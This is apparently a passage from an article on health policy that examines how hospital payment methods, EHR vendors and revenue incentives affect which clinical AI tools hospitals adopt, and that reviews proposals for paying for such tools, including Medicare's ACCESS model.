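A hospital's EHR vendor also affects which tools it uses, mainly predictive ones. Among hospitals with predictive AI, Epic's customers were 39 percentage points more likely than others to get some of it from their EHR vendor. Hospitals that used their vendor's AI reported about 2.5 more uses in total than other AI users. Hospitals may find it easiest to install what their vendor offers, but many get AI elsewhere. Of those that used AI to read images, 73% got it only from other sources, and 85% of generative AI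 users had a product from an outside company.

Hundreds of hospitals installed the first Epic Sepsis Model despite weak evidence that it worked. Weak evidence may deter buyers more when a tool recommends less care, because a missed case is more likely than a false alarm to lead to a lawsuit. Better evidence takes longer to produce because clinical data is hard to get.

Ateev Mehrotra, a health policy researcher at Brown University, suggests in Palmer's article that hospitals' willingness to pay for a tool without reimbursement is a useful sign of its value. If they won't pay, the tool may not add enough value. This is reasonable for software that saves the hospital's own staff time, but not for the heart test program above, because insurers and patients would receive most of the savings. A hospital could refuse to buy that program even if it knew it worked.

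Hospitals are more willing to pay for tools that find additional disease. Palmer reports that NYU Langone is experimenting with AI that looks for osteoporosis on CT scans taken for other reasons, and that Emory is developing a program to find signs of heart disease on mammograms. Such screening may benefit patients, but a researcher at Emory calls it a "triple win" partly because the health system also earns revenue from follow-up care.

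Revenue probably affects which products companies offer more than it affects whether hospitals use AI at all. A company has little reason to develop software that lowers its customers' income, so hospitals may rarely get the chance to refuse such software. Jain and colleagues make the related argument that poor payment options have led the industry to favor tools with financial benefits over tools with clinical ones. If this is right, a survey of what hospitals use would miss most of revenue's effect.

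To test the revenue explanation directly, researchers would need to offer the same test-reducing program to hospitals with different payment methods, or follow hospitals as their payment methods changed. The 2024 and 2025 surveys don't allow this comparison because they don't identify such programs, and they measure payment only roughly.

### Other ways to pay

Parikh and Helmchen (2022), in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*, warn that paying a fee each time a tool is used can lead to overuse. Their alternatives include rewarding outcomes, paying for new tools only for a limited time, and making advance market commitments, in which buyers promise, before a product exists, to pay for it if it meets a set standard. A time limit would help if a tool like the early mammogram software proved useless, because the fee would end unless somebody renewed it. An advance commitment from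 Medicare could give companies a reason to develop a program that reduces testing, but hospitals would still lose revenue by using it unless Medicare also changed how it paid them.

Navathe wants payment to depend more on evidence of clinical benefit. Medicare can already cover a promising but unproven service only if patients join an approved study or registry. Before the fee for plaque analysis became routine, this approach could show whether measuring plaque prevents heart attacks. Medicare has rarely used the option because it is complicated and slow, and Navathe says Congress may need to give CMS new authority.

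PHTI recommends starting with payment rates high enough to encourage adoption, then lowering them as use grows and evidence accumulates. It would tie payment to results and require AI to improve on the care patients would otherwise receive. The initial rate is hard to set because hospitals won't buy the tool if the rate is too low, and may use it on patients who don't need it if the rate is too high. A later cut could also lead hospitals to drop a useful tool or use it only where it is still profitable.

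In July 2026, Medicare began testing one version of this approach, the ten-year ACCESS model, which pays organizations to manage chronic conditions such as high blood pressure. They receive half the money upfront and the rest only if patients reach certain health goals. They don't have to use AI, but the low rates give them a strong reason to automate some of the work. More than 150 organizations have joined, and insurers covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt a similar structure by 2028.

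ACCESS is less suitable for hospitals. A participating organization can't collect other Medicare payments for the patients it enrolls, so a hospital would have to give up its usual fees for them. PHTI expects ACCESS to speed adoption mainly among new companies, which have no income from tests and visits to protect. Blood pressure is also easier to measure than whether an emergency department avoided the right tests. To pay for that result, Medicare would have to track how many tests doctors ordered and what happened to the patients they sent home.
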